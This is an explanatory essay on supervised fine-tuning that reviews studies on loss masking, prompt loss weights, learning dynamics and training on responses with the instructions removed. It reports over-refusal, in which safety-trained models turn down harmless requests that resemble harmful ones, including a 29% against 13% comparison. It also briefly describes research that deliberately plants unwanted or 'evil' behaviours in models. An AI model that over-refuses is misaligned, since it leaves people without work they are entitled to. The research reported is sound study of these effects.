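# Whether prompts or responses drive what supervised fine-tuning teaches a model

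## What a prompt and a response each contribute in supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a language model to reproduce given responses to given prompts. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point in a text it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a model that continues documents. SFT usually comes next, as the first step in turning that model into an assistant.

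Nathan Lambert gives an example in the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training). Given the question "What is the capital of France?", a pretrained model might continue the pattern with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy. After SFT, the model responds that the capital of France is Paris. To teach this, a developer trains the model on thousands of prompt-response pairs, including one with the question as the prompt and the sentence about Paris as the response.

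A prompt is everything the model reads before its response: the system prompt, any earlier turns of the conversation, and the user's message. The system prompt is a standing instruction from whoever deploys the model, such as the instruction to talk like a pirate in Lambert's example. The response is the text that follows, including any written reasoning.

A developer who wants to correct a fault in the finished model, such as a tendency to give harmful advice, can change the prompts or the responses in the training data. It isn't obvious which change would have more effect, since every example contains both a prompt and a response.

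### What the loss scores

Write one training example as a single sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, with the prompt first. The SFT loss is a weighted sum of negative log-probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \,\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

$\theta$ is the model's parameters, $x_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$, and $w_t$ is the weight on that position. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss. With a weight of 1, a token the model assigned probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one it assigned probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training adjusts $\theta$ mostly in response to tokens the model assigned low probability.

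Developers usually set $w_t = 0$ on prompt tokens and $w_t = 1$ on response tokens, which is called loss masking. Thinking Machines, a company with a fine-tuning service, documents its loss in this form, with a weight of 0 or 1 for each token. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka averages the loss over the response tokens and gives a practical reason for the mask. If a record has 1,000 prompt tokens and 50 response tokens, about 95% of the terms in an unmasked loss come from the prompt, so most of the training teaches the model to reproduce what users type. Developers can also choose a prompt loss weight between 0 and 1.

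In a multi-turn conversation, the loss mask determines which text counts as a response. A developer can compute the loss on every assistant turn or only on the last one. If the loss covers only the last turn, the assistant's earlier turns become part of the prompt.

Masking leaves the prompt in the input and removes only its tokens from what the model is trained to predict. Training still scores the probability of each response token *given the prompt*. To compute that probability, the model turns the prompt tokens into internal vectors, which the response positions read from. The gradient (the direction of change that raises or lowers a quantity fastest) flows back through those vectors into the parameters that produced them. As Raschka points out, the model can therefore still learn how the prompt affects the answer. If the sentence about Paris were paired with a question about Germany,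 the scored tokens would be the same, but the model would learn to answer a question about Germany with a sentence about Paris.

### Three roles of a prompt

A prompt's most visible role is as text for the model to predict. Fully masking the prompt removes this role by giving its tokens zero weight in the loss.

A prompt is also the context in which the model learns the response. This is true even when the prompt is masked from the loss, for the reasons above. If the pirate instruction precedes every pirate-style response, the model can learn to talk like a pirate when told to. Without the instruction, the same responses are examples of talking like a pirate unasked.

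Finally, a prompt can be the instruction that produced the response. Lambert notes that large synthetic datasets now work best for most tasks, so a model often wrote the responses. The developer can train the student on a different prompt from the one this teacher model received. The teacher's prompt mattered in *Metacognitive Reuse* (2025), where a 70-billion-parameter teacher wrote one set of reasoning responses normally and another with a list of useful reasoning habits to draw on. Students trained on the second set routinely outperformed students trained on the first, even with the same budget for writing out their reasoning. The list influenced the students through the responses it had shaped. Context distillation relies on this effect, as the developer adds instructions when producing the responses and drops them for training.

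Claims that prompts do or don't matter are hard to assess without knowing which role they concern. An experiment on masking, for instance, tests the first role and leaves the other two unchanged.

### How one training step spreads

Suppose a developer takes a single training step on a prompt $x$ with response $y$. How much does that change the probability of some response $y'$ to another prompt $x'$? Plain gradient descent on the masked loss moves the parameters by $\eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the log-probability as a straight line over the length of that small move, then gives

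$$\Delta \log p(y' \mid x') \;\approx\; \eta\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta \log p(y' \mid x'),\; \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x) \big\rangle$$

with an error of order $\eta^2$. The inner product is positive when the parameter changes that make $y$ likelier after $x$ also make $y'$ likelier after $x'$. If the two sets of changes have nothing to do with each other it is near zero, and if they conflict it is negative. The rule is symmetric, as *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves up to the same error: a step on the first pair raises the second as much as a step on the second would raise the first.

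Each gradient belongs to a prompt and a response together. A stripped-down case makes this easier to see. Let the response be one token, let $h(x)$ be the vector by which the model represents the prompt, and let training change only the final layer, which turns that vector into probabilities. The inner product then splits into two factors:

$$\langle h(x'), h(x)\rangle \;\times\; \big\langle e_{y'} - p(\cdot \mid x'),\; e_{y} - p(\cdot \mid x)\big\rangle$$

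where $e_y$ is a list of zeros with a 1 at token $y$. The first factor measures how alike the two prompts are in the model's own representation. The second compares the gaps between what the model predicts and the two responses, and prompts come into it as well, because the prediction depends on the prompt.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one that opens a reply in French and one that opens a reply in English, and the model gives French a probability of 0.1 under both prompts. For a training step towards French, the second factor is $0.9^2 + 0.9^2 = 1.62$. If the training prompt also includes a request for French, so that the model already gives French a probability of 0.95 there, the factor drops to $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.09$. The same response then pushes the model towards French under the other prompt only one-eighteenth as strongly, before counting the effect of the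 added request on $h(x)$. Inoculation prompts, which include a request during training for a trait the developer does not want the model to keep, may work partly in this way.

Ren and Sutherland (2025) used a fuller version of this rule to study fine-tuning in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, and Ren (2025) derives it in the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. They write the change as $-\eta\,\mathcal{A}\,\mathcal{K}\,\mathcal{G}$. $\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between the model's prediction and the training target, which drives the change. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similar the training example and the observed example are, based on the gradients of the model's raw scores. $\mathcal{A}$ adjusts the result according to the model's current prediction on the observed example. In Ren's first demonstration, which uses handwritten digits, one training step on an image of a 4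 raises the probability of the label "4" for an image of a 9, which looks similar, but hardly affects an image of a 0. For language models, $\mathcal{K}$ compares whole sequences of prompt and response, so two examples with similar prompts can still have little influence on each other.

To test the account, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned models of roughly 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from standard preference datasets. They tracked the probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts. The probability of the response in the training data rose steadily. The probability of its rephrasings rose at first, then fell as the shrinking gap pushed it up less and the trained response took up more of the available probability. The probability of scrambled versions fell throughout.

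In the result most relevant to prompts, Ren and Sutherland measured the probability that a model answers question A with the response for question B. This probability kept rising throughout training, though more slowly than that of the correct response. Ren attributes the rise to two effects. Training on question A makes similar-looking responses more likely, and training on question B makes its own response more likely even when the prompt is question A. The rise should be larger when the two questions share a topic. Ren offers this as a hypothetical explanation of one kind of hallucination, in which a model takes a phrase that was right in one setting and uses it in another. The result is evidence that training on a response to one prompt can make that response more likely under another, and that similarity between the prompts probably affects how much.

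The same issue arises in practice with refusals. Safety training can make a model over-refuse, meaning that it turns down harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies Ren and Sutherland's formula to this problem to analyze how training on one prompt changes the answer to another, and simplifies the calculation by considering only the first token of the response.

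This analysis is an approximation for one small step. Real training takes many steps and commonly uses optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient before applying it. Ren accepts that the neglected terms can matter over a long run, and assumes that examples keep roughly the same relative influence on one another throughout training. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2025) gives some independent reason to trust a first-order approximation. It shows that when an explicit penalty holds a model close to its pretrained parameters, fine-tuning becomes equivalent to learning with a fixed similarity measure from the same family as $\mathcal{K}$. I would not extend that result to long or aggressive fine-tuning without checking.

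### Two views of where the learning comes from

Many practitioners hold that a model learns mainly from the responses. Lambert writes in the RLHF Book that "The completions are what the model actually learns from", using "completions" to mean responses, because developers usually mask the prompts so that the model does not learn to predict them. He therefore advises spending effort on the quality of the responses. He also recommends prompts that resemble the tasks the model will later face.

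The reason he gives is correct, but it supports a weaker claim than the slogan makes. Masking stops the model from learning to write prompts. The prompt still serves as context and still plays a role in producing the response.

Better support for the view comes from how stable some trained behaviour is when the prompt changes. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) compares models before and after fine-tuning on written reasoning about conflicting evidence, using three test prompts of different lengths. Before fine-tuning, the gap between the best and worst prompt was 0.240 to 0.398 on a score for refusing appropriately, and 0.620 to 0.823 on a score for factual grounding. After fine-tuning, the models no longer needed the detailed instructions, and shortening the prompt barely changed the results. However, this finding concerns test prompts, and different training prompts might have produced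 a less stable model.

The rival view is that the response supplies a behaviour while the prompt determines when and how widely it applies. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on malicious responses and had another model score its later answers for evil from 0 to 100. The score was 91.9 after ordinary training, but 31.5 when they put requests for evil behaviour in front of the same training data and removed them for the test. Their loss covered the prompt tokens as well as the responses, which slightly complicates the comparison, but they report that the main conclusions hold either way.

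A stronger hypothesis from Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team is that certain prompts might make a model generalize strangely even if every response to them were perfect. The team's example is a dataset made up entirely of trick questions.

Both views fit the first-order rule, and they may both be right about different things, but they imply different results when a developer changes the training data. If responses mostly determine what the model learns, replacing them should change its traits even when the prompts stay the same, and rewording the prompts should have little effect. If prompts determine how widely a behaviour appears, rewording them should change where it appears even when the responses stay the same. A developer can test these predictions by changing either the prompts or the responses and holding the other fixed.

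*Imprinting* (2026) carries out the first half of that test cleanly. Three versions of a teacher model, one ordinary, one inclined to accept harmful requests and one inclined to avoid harm, answered the same science and mathematics questions. The researchers kept only the questions that all three teachers could answer correctly, and trained each student on one teacher's correct answers. The training data contained no harmful requests or refusals, so any difference in how the students handle harm has to come from the responses.

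Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, kept the responses fixed and varied the prompt. Choi trained models on 10,000 examples to label a passage as relevant or irrelevant to a search query, changing only the instruction at the top of the prompt. One instruction was short and another spelled out a strict definition of relevance. Choi then tested each model with paraphrased instructions and measured how much its ranking performance varied between them. In Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, fine-tuning cut that variation by about 54% to 71%, whichever training instruction Choi used. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the amount of variation reliably depended on the training instruction. Gemma-2-9B showed the same tendency, though not conclusively, and Mistral-7B did not. So the wording of a training prompt can matter when the responses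 are fixed, but in this task it did not matter for every model.

Both kinds of comparison are limited because a response has to make sense after its prompt. An experimenter who keeps the responses can add an instruction or reword a question, but can't replace a chemistry question with a request for a poem. Responses are easier to replace entirely, because several teachers can answer the same question. A larger effect from swapping responses may therefore reflect a larger swap. The results also won't give a fixed percentage for each side. In the simplified case above, the influence of a training step is a product, so the effect of changing the response depends on the prompt.

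## Experiments on which tokens are scored

One way to test the prompt's role in training is to vary the prompt loss weight while keeping the data fixed. Raising the weight trains the model more strongly to predict prompts without changing the loss on the response.

Full masking is still the usual choice. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), for instance, scores only the assistant's reasoning and final answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes scoring every assistant turn for the ordinary version of the model, and one turn at a time for the version that reasons before answering. The reasoning version therefore gets up to five training samples per conversation. Besides the wasted training Raschka points to, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a loss on prompts can lead a model to memorize them instead of learning to respond to them.

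### The 2024 studies of prompt loss

Until January 2024, OpenAI's fine-tuning service offered a prompt loss weight, set to 0.01 by default. OpenAI claimed in its documentation that a small weight could stabilize training on short responses. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning: Does Prompt Loss Matter?*, could find no study that had checked this claim, so they ran one.

They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter Llama models at ten weights between 0 and 1 on three versions of Alpaca, a dataset of instructions with model-written responses. They scored the resulting sixty models on thirteen benchmarks. They found no significant relationship between the weight and the scores for the two versions in which the average response was several times as long as the prompt. For the third version, in which the average response was less than a tenth as long as the prompt, the scores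 rose and then fell as the weight grew, and the fitted quadratic peaked at about 0.24.

That peak is an average over tasks with quite different best weights. The best weight was between 0.01 and 0.1 on four benchmarks of multiple-choice questions and short answers, and close to 1 on the two benchmarks of long answers. Choosing the right weight made a difference of about twenty percentage points on the long-answer benchmarks and less than two on the others.

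The way Huerta-Enochian and Ko built the short-response data probably explains part of this. They inverted the original examples, so the prompt was mostly a long AI-written answer and the response was the question behind it. At a prompt weight of 1, the model was therefore practising writing long answers, and it is not very surprising that this helped on benchmarks of long answers. Ordinary chat data doesn't offer this practice, because its prompts are users' messages. The follow-up experiments on two other datasets found the same rise and fall, but only after the same inversion. On the unmodified versions, the relationship was weaker and scores generally rose with the weight.

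The results contradicted OpenAI's explanation that a small weight stabilizes training, since the training loss fluctuated more at small weights than at zero. Small weights did keep the model's parameters closer to their pretrained values, while larger weights reduced how much of the training data the model could recite. Huerta-Enochian and Ko therefore treat prompt loss as a form of regularization, which restrains a model from fitting its training examples too closely. Four standard regularizers, including weight decay and dropout, did not reach the same combined score. All of these runs used a single random seed.

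Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, compared only zero and full loss on the prompt. They called training with full loss Instruction Modelling, and left out the fixed tokens that mark whose turn it is. They trained Llama-2-7B on seven datasets of about 1,000 to 13,500 examples. Full loss raised the average score on 18 standard language tasks for every dataset, by 0.5 to 2.5 points.

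The results on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges whether an answer beats a reference answer, were less consistent. The win rate rose from 4.4% to 9.8% on one dataset and from 21.5% to 30.8% on another, but stayed at 33% on LIMA, a set of about a thousand carefully chosen examples. Shi and colleagues highlight the first gain, which more than doubled the win rate but started from a very low base.

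Full loss helped more when prompts were long and responses short, and when there were fewer examples. A dataset whose prompts were about 25 times as long as its responses gained more than one whose prompts were half as long as its responses. Shi and colleagues checked the effect of dataset size by drawing samples of different sizes from one large dataset while holding the ratio of prompt length to response length at about 10.

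Both patterns suggest overfitting, as do the losses. On LIMA, the model trained with full loss had a slightly higher loss on the training responses than the masked model (1.45 against 1.37) but a lower loss on new responses (1.17 against 1.32). Much of the benefit of full loss also came from limiting the damage done by fine-tuning. Llama-2-7B scored 49.3 on the 18 tasks before fine-tuning, and its score fell below that on all seven datasets with masked training and on six with full loss. Shi and colleagues also tried penalizing the model for drifting from the original model's predictions. This prevented nearly all the damage, but the model barely learned to follow instructions. They do not propose full loss as a general replacement for masking.

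### Weighted Instruction Tuning

In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) varied the weight on response tokens as well as prompt tokens, a method they call Weighted Instruction Tuning. Each weight could take six values from 0 to 1, which gives 35 settings after excluding the one where both are zero. They fine-tuned five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters at every setting on each of three datasets, producing 525 fine-tuned models. The datasets were LIMA, a cleaned version of Alpaca with 52,000 examples, and 150,000 examples from the Tülu-v2 mixture. The five benchmarks covered knowledge (MMLU), reasoning (BBH), instructions that a program can check (IFEval), and conversation (AlpacaEval and MT-Bench).

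The standard loss, which gives prompts a weight of 0 and responses a weight of 1, did not have the best average score in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Giving both a weight of 1 was best in one. The best setting beat the standard loss by a relative 6.55% on average. Six combinations gained more than 10%, with a maximum of 20% for Mistral-7B on Alpaca, and the other nine gained less than 5%. Chatterjee and colleagues recommend a prompt weight of 0 to 0.5 and a response weight of 0.5 to 1.

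These figures overstate the method's benefit, because Chatterjee and colleagues picked the best of 35 settings using the same benchmarks they used to measure the gain. Suppose the weights made no difference and the scores varied only by chance. The standard loss would then have a 1/35 chance of scoring best in any one combination, and about a 65% chance of not scoring best in any of the fifteen, since $(34/35)^{15} \approx 0.65$. The fact that it never scored best is therefore weak evidence that the weights matter, though chance is a less plausible explanation for the largest gains.

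The count of winning weights is also stronger evidence for masking than it first appears. Across the 75 cases obtained by taking each benchmark separately, a non-zero prompt weight was best in 43. A prompt weight of zero was best in the other 32, though only five of the 35 settings have one. Some of those 32 cases had a response weight below 1, but when the prompt weight is zero, lowering the response weight only multiplies the standard loss by a constant. That amounts to a lower learning rate at most, and with an optimiser like Adam it should change very little. The best setting for Mistral-7B on Tülu-v2, for example, had no prompt loss, so its reported gain of 1.57% can't come from predicting prompts.

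Chatterjee and colleagues also found that higher prompt weights correlated with longer responses relative to prompts, the reverse of the 2024 results. But the rank correlation was 0.5 across only three datasets, and 0.5 is the smallest magnitude possible with three untied points.

The results on prompt wording are more useful. Chatterjee and colleagues measured how much each model's behaviour shifted when they misspelled, reworded or reformatted a prompt without changing its meaning. The standard loss produced the least sensitive model in only one of the 15 combinations, and it often left a model more sensitive than before fine-tuning. Lower response weights consistently reduced the sensitivity. They also worked better on IFEval, while higher weights worked better on the conversational benchmarks. Higher response weights seem to improve fluency but make models somewhat more sensitive to prompt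 wording.

To see whether the gains last, they then trained all 525 models on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, using direct preference optimization. The average gain over the standard loss was 8.01% when they chose the best setting after this stage, and 2.44% when they kept the setting that had been best before it. The smaller figure is the better guide for developers, who have to choose the setting before preference training.

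Models trained on Tülu-v2 with a response weight of zero, which meant they learned only to predict prompts, still improved on the untuned models on every benchmark except AlpacaEval. Training the same way on the two smaller datasets improved results mainly on IFEval. Ordinary masked training lowered the probability that models assigned to the prompts, while the probability of the responses hardly changed in most of the models examined. Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that becoming worse at predicting prompts hurts a model's grasp of instructions, though they did not test that link directly.

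### The case for masking everything but the assistant's turns

Alignment researchers who fine-tune models on chat data often hold the much firmer view that developers should mask everything except the assistant's responses. One developer skipped the mask in 2021, and his customer-service model made a grossly inappropriate sexual remark while he was demonstrating it to a potential client. He eventually worked out that the model was repeating something a user had once said to it.

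Practitioners have offered two further reasons for masking prompts. Many projects use LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added parameters, and predicting prompts may use up some of their limited capacity. System prompts are also often identical across a dataset, so without masking the model trains on the same passage many times. It may memorize the passage and get worse at other things, as models do when text is repeated too often in training. Researchers who deliberately plant behaviours in models report that masking makes this easier to do without hurting the models' other abilities.

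A reasonable objection to the worry about unmasked loss is that models often improve when they train on side tasks related to their main task, and pretraining depends on this. The worry is also mainly about research, and its proponents are less sure that unmasked loss would often cause strange effects in commercial fine-tuning.

The benchmark gains and the customer-service story are compatible, partly because the effect of a given prompt-token weight depends on how long the prompt is relative to the response. In Raschka's record of 1,000 prompt tokens and 50 response tokens, a weight of 0.01 gives the prompt a total weight of 10 against the response's 50, so the model still learns mostly from the response, and the prompt mildly restrains overfitting. At 0.1 the prompt outweighs the response two to one, and at full weight the model mainly learns to write user turns.

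No benchmark in these studies checks whether a model has started to talk like its users. MMLU and AlpacaEval score its answers, so a model could gain two points on them and also have learned to reproduce a customer's abuse. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides more direct evidence by measuring how often training prompts could be recovered almost word for word from a fine-tuned model. Masking the prompts lowered the rate for every model and dataset tested, but did not remove the risk.

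The content of the prompts also matters, because loss on a prompt teaches the model to write that prompt, whether it contains a polished AI answer, as in the inverted Alpaca data, or insults. This is a good reason to mask prompts when studying how a trait spreads. If the prompts request harmful behaviour and the loss covers them, the model also learns to write harmful requests, and the experimenter can't easily separate that effect from what the responses taught.

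### Masking part of the response

Developers can also mask part of a response. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) did this in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* with a deliberately trivial behaviour, putting the final answer in a box with the typesetting command `\boxed{}`. They trained Qwen3-4B on 150 simple maths word problems with boxed answers, then counted how often it boxed its answers to questions from seven other areas, such as gift advice and technical help.

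The model trained on the examples alone mostly limited boxed answers to maths. In a second version of the data, every response opened with the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}." A third version kept that sentence but masked the boxed answer. Other versions used openings that did not mention boxes.

| Training responses | Non-maths answers boxed |
|---|---|
| Examples only | 10.3% |
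| Opening sentence states the boxing rule | 94.5% |
| Same, with the boxed answer masked | 97.4% |
| Opens "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| Opens "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| Other filler openings | 21.5–24.7% |

The opening sentence is part of the response, so training probably teaches the model to write it, including for questions about gifts. Having written that it boxes its answers, the model then probably boxes the answer to match. When de la Fuente and Conmy put the sentence at the start of a model's reply, boxing also became more likely. The sentence doesn't have to come first. In a separate run with a newer Qwen model, they spread it over the first five sentence positions, and the rate was still 95.6%.

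The masked version shows that a behaviour can spread even when no loss is computed on the behaviour itself. The model must already have known how to write a box, since nothing in this training taught it to. It learned to announce the rule, and the announcement then led it to write the box. Masking an unwanted behaviour in the responses may therefore achieve very little if a sentence that commits the model to it is left unmasked. The small difference between 94.5% and 97.4% is not evidence that masking helps, and de la Fuente and Conmy do not read it that way.

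This is weaker evidence about learning from text that a model only reads. The boxed answer comes at the very end of the response, so almost no scored text follows it. The sentence stating the boxing rule was also trained on with full loss. If that sentence had been in a masked prompt, the model would not have been trained to write it, and might have learned to box answers only when a prompt contained the rule.

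The filler openings are harder to explain. A sentence about "a larger set of problems" has nothing to do with boxes, yet it raised the rate from 10.3% to 62.5%. De la Fuente and Conmy suggest that it may encourage the model to treat any question as a problem with a formatted answer, but they say they have no explanation. A fixed opening might also help by making responses to gift questions and maths questions start identically, so that what follows is more alike, but this would not by itself explain why the rates for different fillers range from 21.5% to 62.5%.

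The puzzle limits how much of the gain we can attribute to the stated rule. The rule added 84 percentage points over the examples alone, 73 over the least effective filler, and 32 over the most effective. The same paper's experiments with richer traits, which change the whole response, are a better test of whether reasons help.

### Text that a model reads but never has to predict

Pretraining experiments show more clearly what unscored text can teach. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on about 4 billion tokens, roughly 5% of them from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. In one version, they masked the loss on sentences that a classifier had flagged as toxic or possibly toxic. Those sentences stayed in the model's context when it predicted the harmless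 text after them.

A simple classifier trained on the masked model's internal vectors then recognized toxic comments better than one trained on the vectors of a model trained to predict the same documents in full. The masked model also generated much less toxic text. Training only on the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the gain seems to have come from having the toxic ones in the input. This was continued pretraining rather than SFT, but masking works the same way in both.

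Masking can change how well a model ties a behaviour to a cue. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers placed a made-up marker token throughout the data for a training stage before SFT. They trained two models identically, except that one had to predict the marker and the other only received it as input. After fine-tuning on risky advice, the model that had only received the marker as input was markedly safer under a plain assistant prompt. The researchers call the mechanism poorly understood. One possibility is that a model that never learns to write the marker is less likely to produce the cue itself.

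*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) corrupted tokens in a predictable way and found that the corruption did more damage when the tokens served as context for later predictions than when they served as prediction targets. Masking the loss on a bad token does not remove this larger harm, because the token remains in the context for later predictions.

Every model in the prompt-loss studies received the full prompts as input, whether or not the loss included prompt tokens. The studies therefore measure only what a model gains from learning to *predict* prompts, which appears to be modest and to depend on the data.

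Measuring what a model gains from having the prompt as context requires changing what the model reads, not just which tokens are scored. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests both changes in pretraining. One condition masks the loss on unwanted tokens, and another also replaces them with a placeholder, because a model may still learn about text it can see. The SFT equivalent of the second condition is response-only training, which deletes the instruction from each example and keeps the response.

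## Training on responses with the instructions removed

Response-only training, or response tuning, removes the instructions from the training data, but the developer still tests the model with instructions. The baseline is instruction tuning, which is SFT on the full instruction-response pairs.

Instruction tuning raises $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of the response $y$ given the instruction $x$, for the pairs in the data. Response tuning raises $p(y)$, the probability of the response with no instruction before it, but the model is tested on its responses to instructions, which depend on $p(y \mid x)$. If the model still answers questions properly, it must have learned most of the connection between instructions and responses in pretraining.

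An idealized calculation shows how this could work. Suppose training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor $w(y)$ that is the same for every prompt. Then

$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, w(y)}{\sum_{y'} p_{\text{old}}(y' \mid x)\, w(y')}$$

Suppose the prompt asks for a tiramisu recipe. The pretrained model gives a good recipe a probability of $10^{-6}$ and a good answer about income tax a probability of $10^{-9}$. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to text that isn't an answer, such as more requests for recipes. If training makes both answers $10^8$ times more likely relative to all other text, the recipe ends up with a probability of about 99% and the tax answer with about 0.1%. The training never linked the recipe to the request, but the pretrained model already made the recipe a thousand times as likely as the tax answer.

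### Response tuning against instruction tuning

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on only the responses from the 1,030 examples of LIMA. They replaced each instruction with an empty string and kept the markers that show whose turn it is. They compared each response-tuned model with the same model trained on the full instruction-response pairs, using AlpacaEval with a correction for answer length. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

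Response-tuned Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the untuned model. For OLMo-7B, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%. The second result matters because OLMo's developers did not intentionally include instruction data in pretraining. Other developers increasingly do, which would make the result much less surprising.

Two shortcuts might have explained the results. The model could have picked up what to do from the words "user" and "assistant" in the markers, but changing them to "A" and "B" only lowered Llama's win rate to 41.8%. About a tenth of the responses also opened by restating the question. After Hewitt and colleagues had a model rewrite those openings, response-tuned OLMo still won 43.3% of the time. Rewriting the openings can't remove every clue to the question, since a list of tips for strong passwords makes its question easy to guess however it begins.

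Hewitt and colleagues also tested their explanation directly by checking, for pairs of examples from Alpaca, whether a model gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than the response to the other instruction. A model whose probabilities didn't depend on the instruction would score 50%. Llama-2-7B scored 80.4% untuned and 77.4% after instruction tuning, while OLMo scored 74.5% and 74.3%. These figures may understate the models' ability to match responses to instructions, because the probability of a whole response shrinks with its length, so a short wrong response can be more probable than a long correct one.

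### Narrow tasks and hand-written rules

The calculation above suggests that the model needs to learn what good responses look like in general. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by training on a single narrow task, this time with the prompts left in. The table gives win rates against the model instruction-tuned on LIMA.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
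| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Every dataset except chess brought out some general instruction following. A model trained only on poems could explain in prose how US states got their names. Chess-trained models answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues speculate that this is partly because games begin with one of a few standard moves, which makes the start of the response very predictable.

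If training on poems had made poems more likely by the same factor after every prompt, the poetry model should have answered other prompts in verse. It didn't, so the idealized calculation is wrong here. But these models were trained with the prompts included, so they could learn to write poems when someone asks for one. The maths-trained model followed its training style closely on questions that resembled its training prompts. On most others, it wrote ordinary answers and then added four hash signs and a number, the way the training solutions ended. I read this as evidence that prompts limit where a style applies, which is nearly the opposite of what people tend to conclude from the paper.

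The rule-based adapter is cleaner because it involves no training. At each step, it multiplies the pretrained model's probabilities by those of a tiny hand-written model and rescales them to sum to one.

$$p(w \mid \text{context}) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w \mid \text{context}) \times p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid \text{context})$$

The rules give each token a score, and adding $s$ to a score multiplies the token's probability by $e^s$ before rescaling. The first rule raises the score for ending the response as the response gets longer. The second penalizes any token the response has already used. The third changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. For example, it lowers the score of "I" by 5, which divides its probability by about 150 before rescaling. Untuned models often open a mistaken refusal with "I" and "should".

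With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons, and removing any one rule lowered that to between 10.4% and 16.3%. None of the rules depends on the instruction, so any connection between the answers and the instruction comes from the pretrained model. The answers were not great, though, and Hewitt and colleagues consider only one of the three they print really good.

### Response tuning with more models, and with refusals

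An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, ran a similar study at about the same time. They stripped the template further by deleting the marker that opens the user's turn along with the instruction, so each training example was the assistant marker followed by a response. The user marker appeared at test time but never during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on the responses from Alpaca, LIMA and Dolly, a set of 15,000 human-written examples.

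Human raters judged 97% of answers from Llama-3.1-8B acceptable after response tuning on Alpaca, compared with 99% after instruction tuning and 5% with no tuning. The gap was wider for Gemma-2-9B trained on Dolly, where raters accepted 84% of answers after response tuning and 98% after instruction tuning.

"Acceptable" is a forgiving standard. The gap between response tuning and instruction tuning is clearer on InFoBench, which breaks instructions into separate requirements and counts how many the response meets. Untuned Llama-3.1-8B met 36% of them. Trained on Alpaca, it met 69% after response tuning and 77% after instruction tuning. Across the four models, response tuning produced roughly 80% to 90% of the improvement from instruction tuning. In one example, the user asked for semicolon-separated keywords in brackets after each exam question. The response-tuned model put them before the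 question and used commas.

Refusals are a harder test because the model has to learn which requests to refuse. An and colleagues mixed up to 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary responses and measured how many harmful requests each model refused, averaged over four test sets. The table gives the results with 500 refusals. In each cell, the first figure is for training with the instructions and the second is for training on responses alone.

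| Model | Alpaca | Dolly | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 92% / 88% | 93% / 65% | 80% / 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91% / 62% | 92% / 71% | 77% / 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 89% / 49% | 87% / 39% | 69% / 41% |

An and colleagues conclude that models trained only on responses refuse harmful requests nearly as often as models trained the ordinary way. That is fair for Gemma-2-9B trained on Alpaca but overstated for Mistral-7B, which refused about half as often when trained without the instructions. The gap was also large for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. They note that it mostly closes in the larger Gemma, but Mistral's gap suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. Response tuning led to more refusals of harmful requests in only one case, Llama-3.1-8B trained on LIMA. That gain is less impressive because the model also refused 29% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, against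 13% for the version trained with instructions.

The models did learn from the refusals in their training data. Response-tuned Mistral refused only 18% to 24% of harmful requests when that data contained no refusals. But the refusals often mention what was requested, such as violence towards animals, so deleting the requests didn't delete all information about them.

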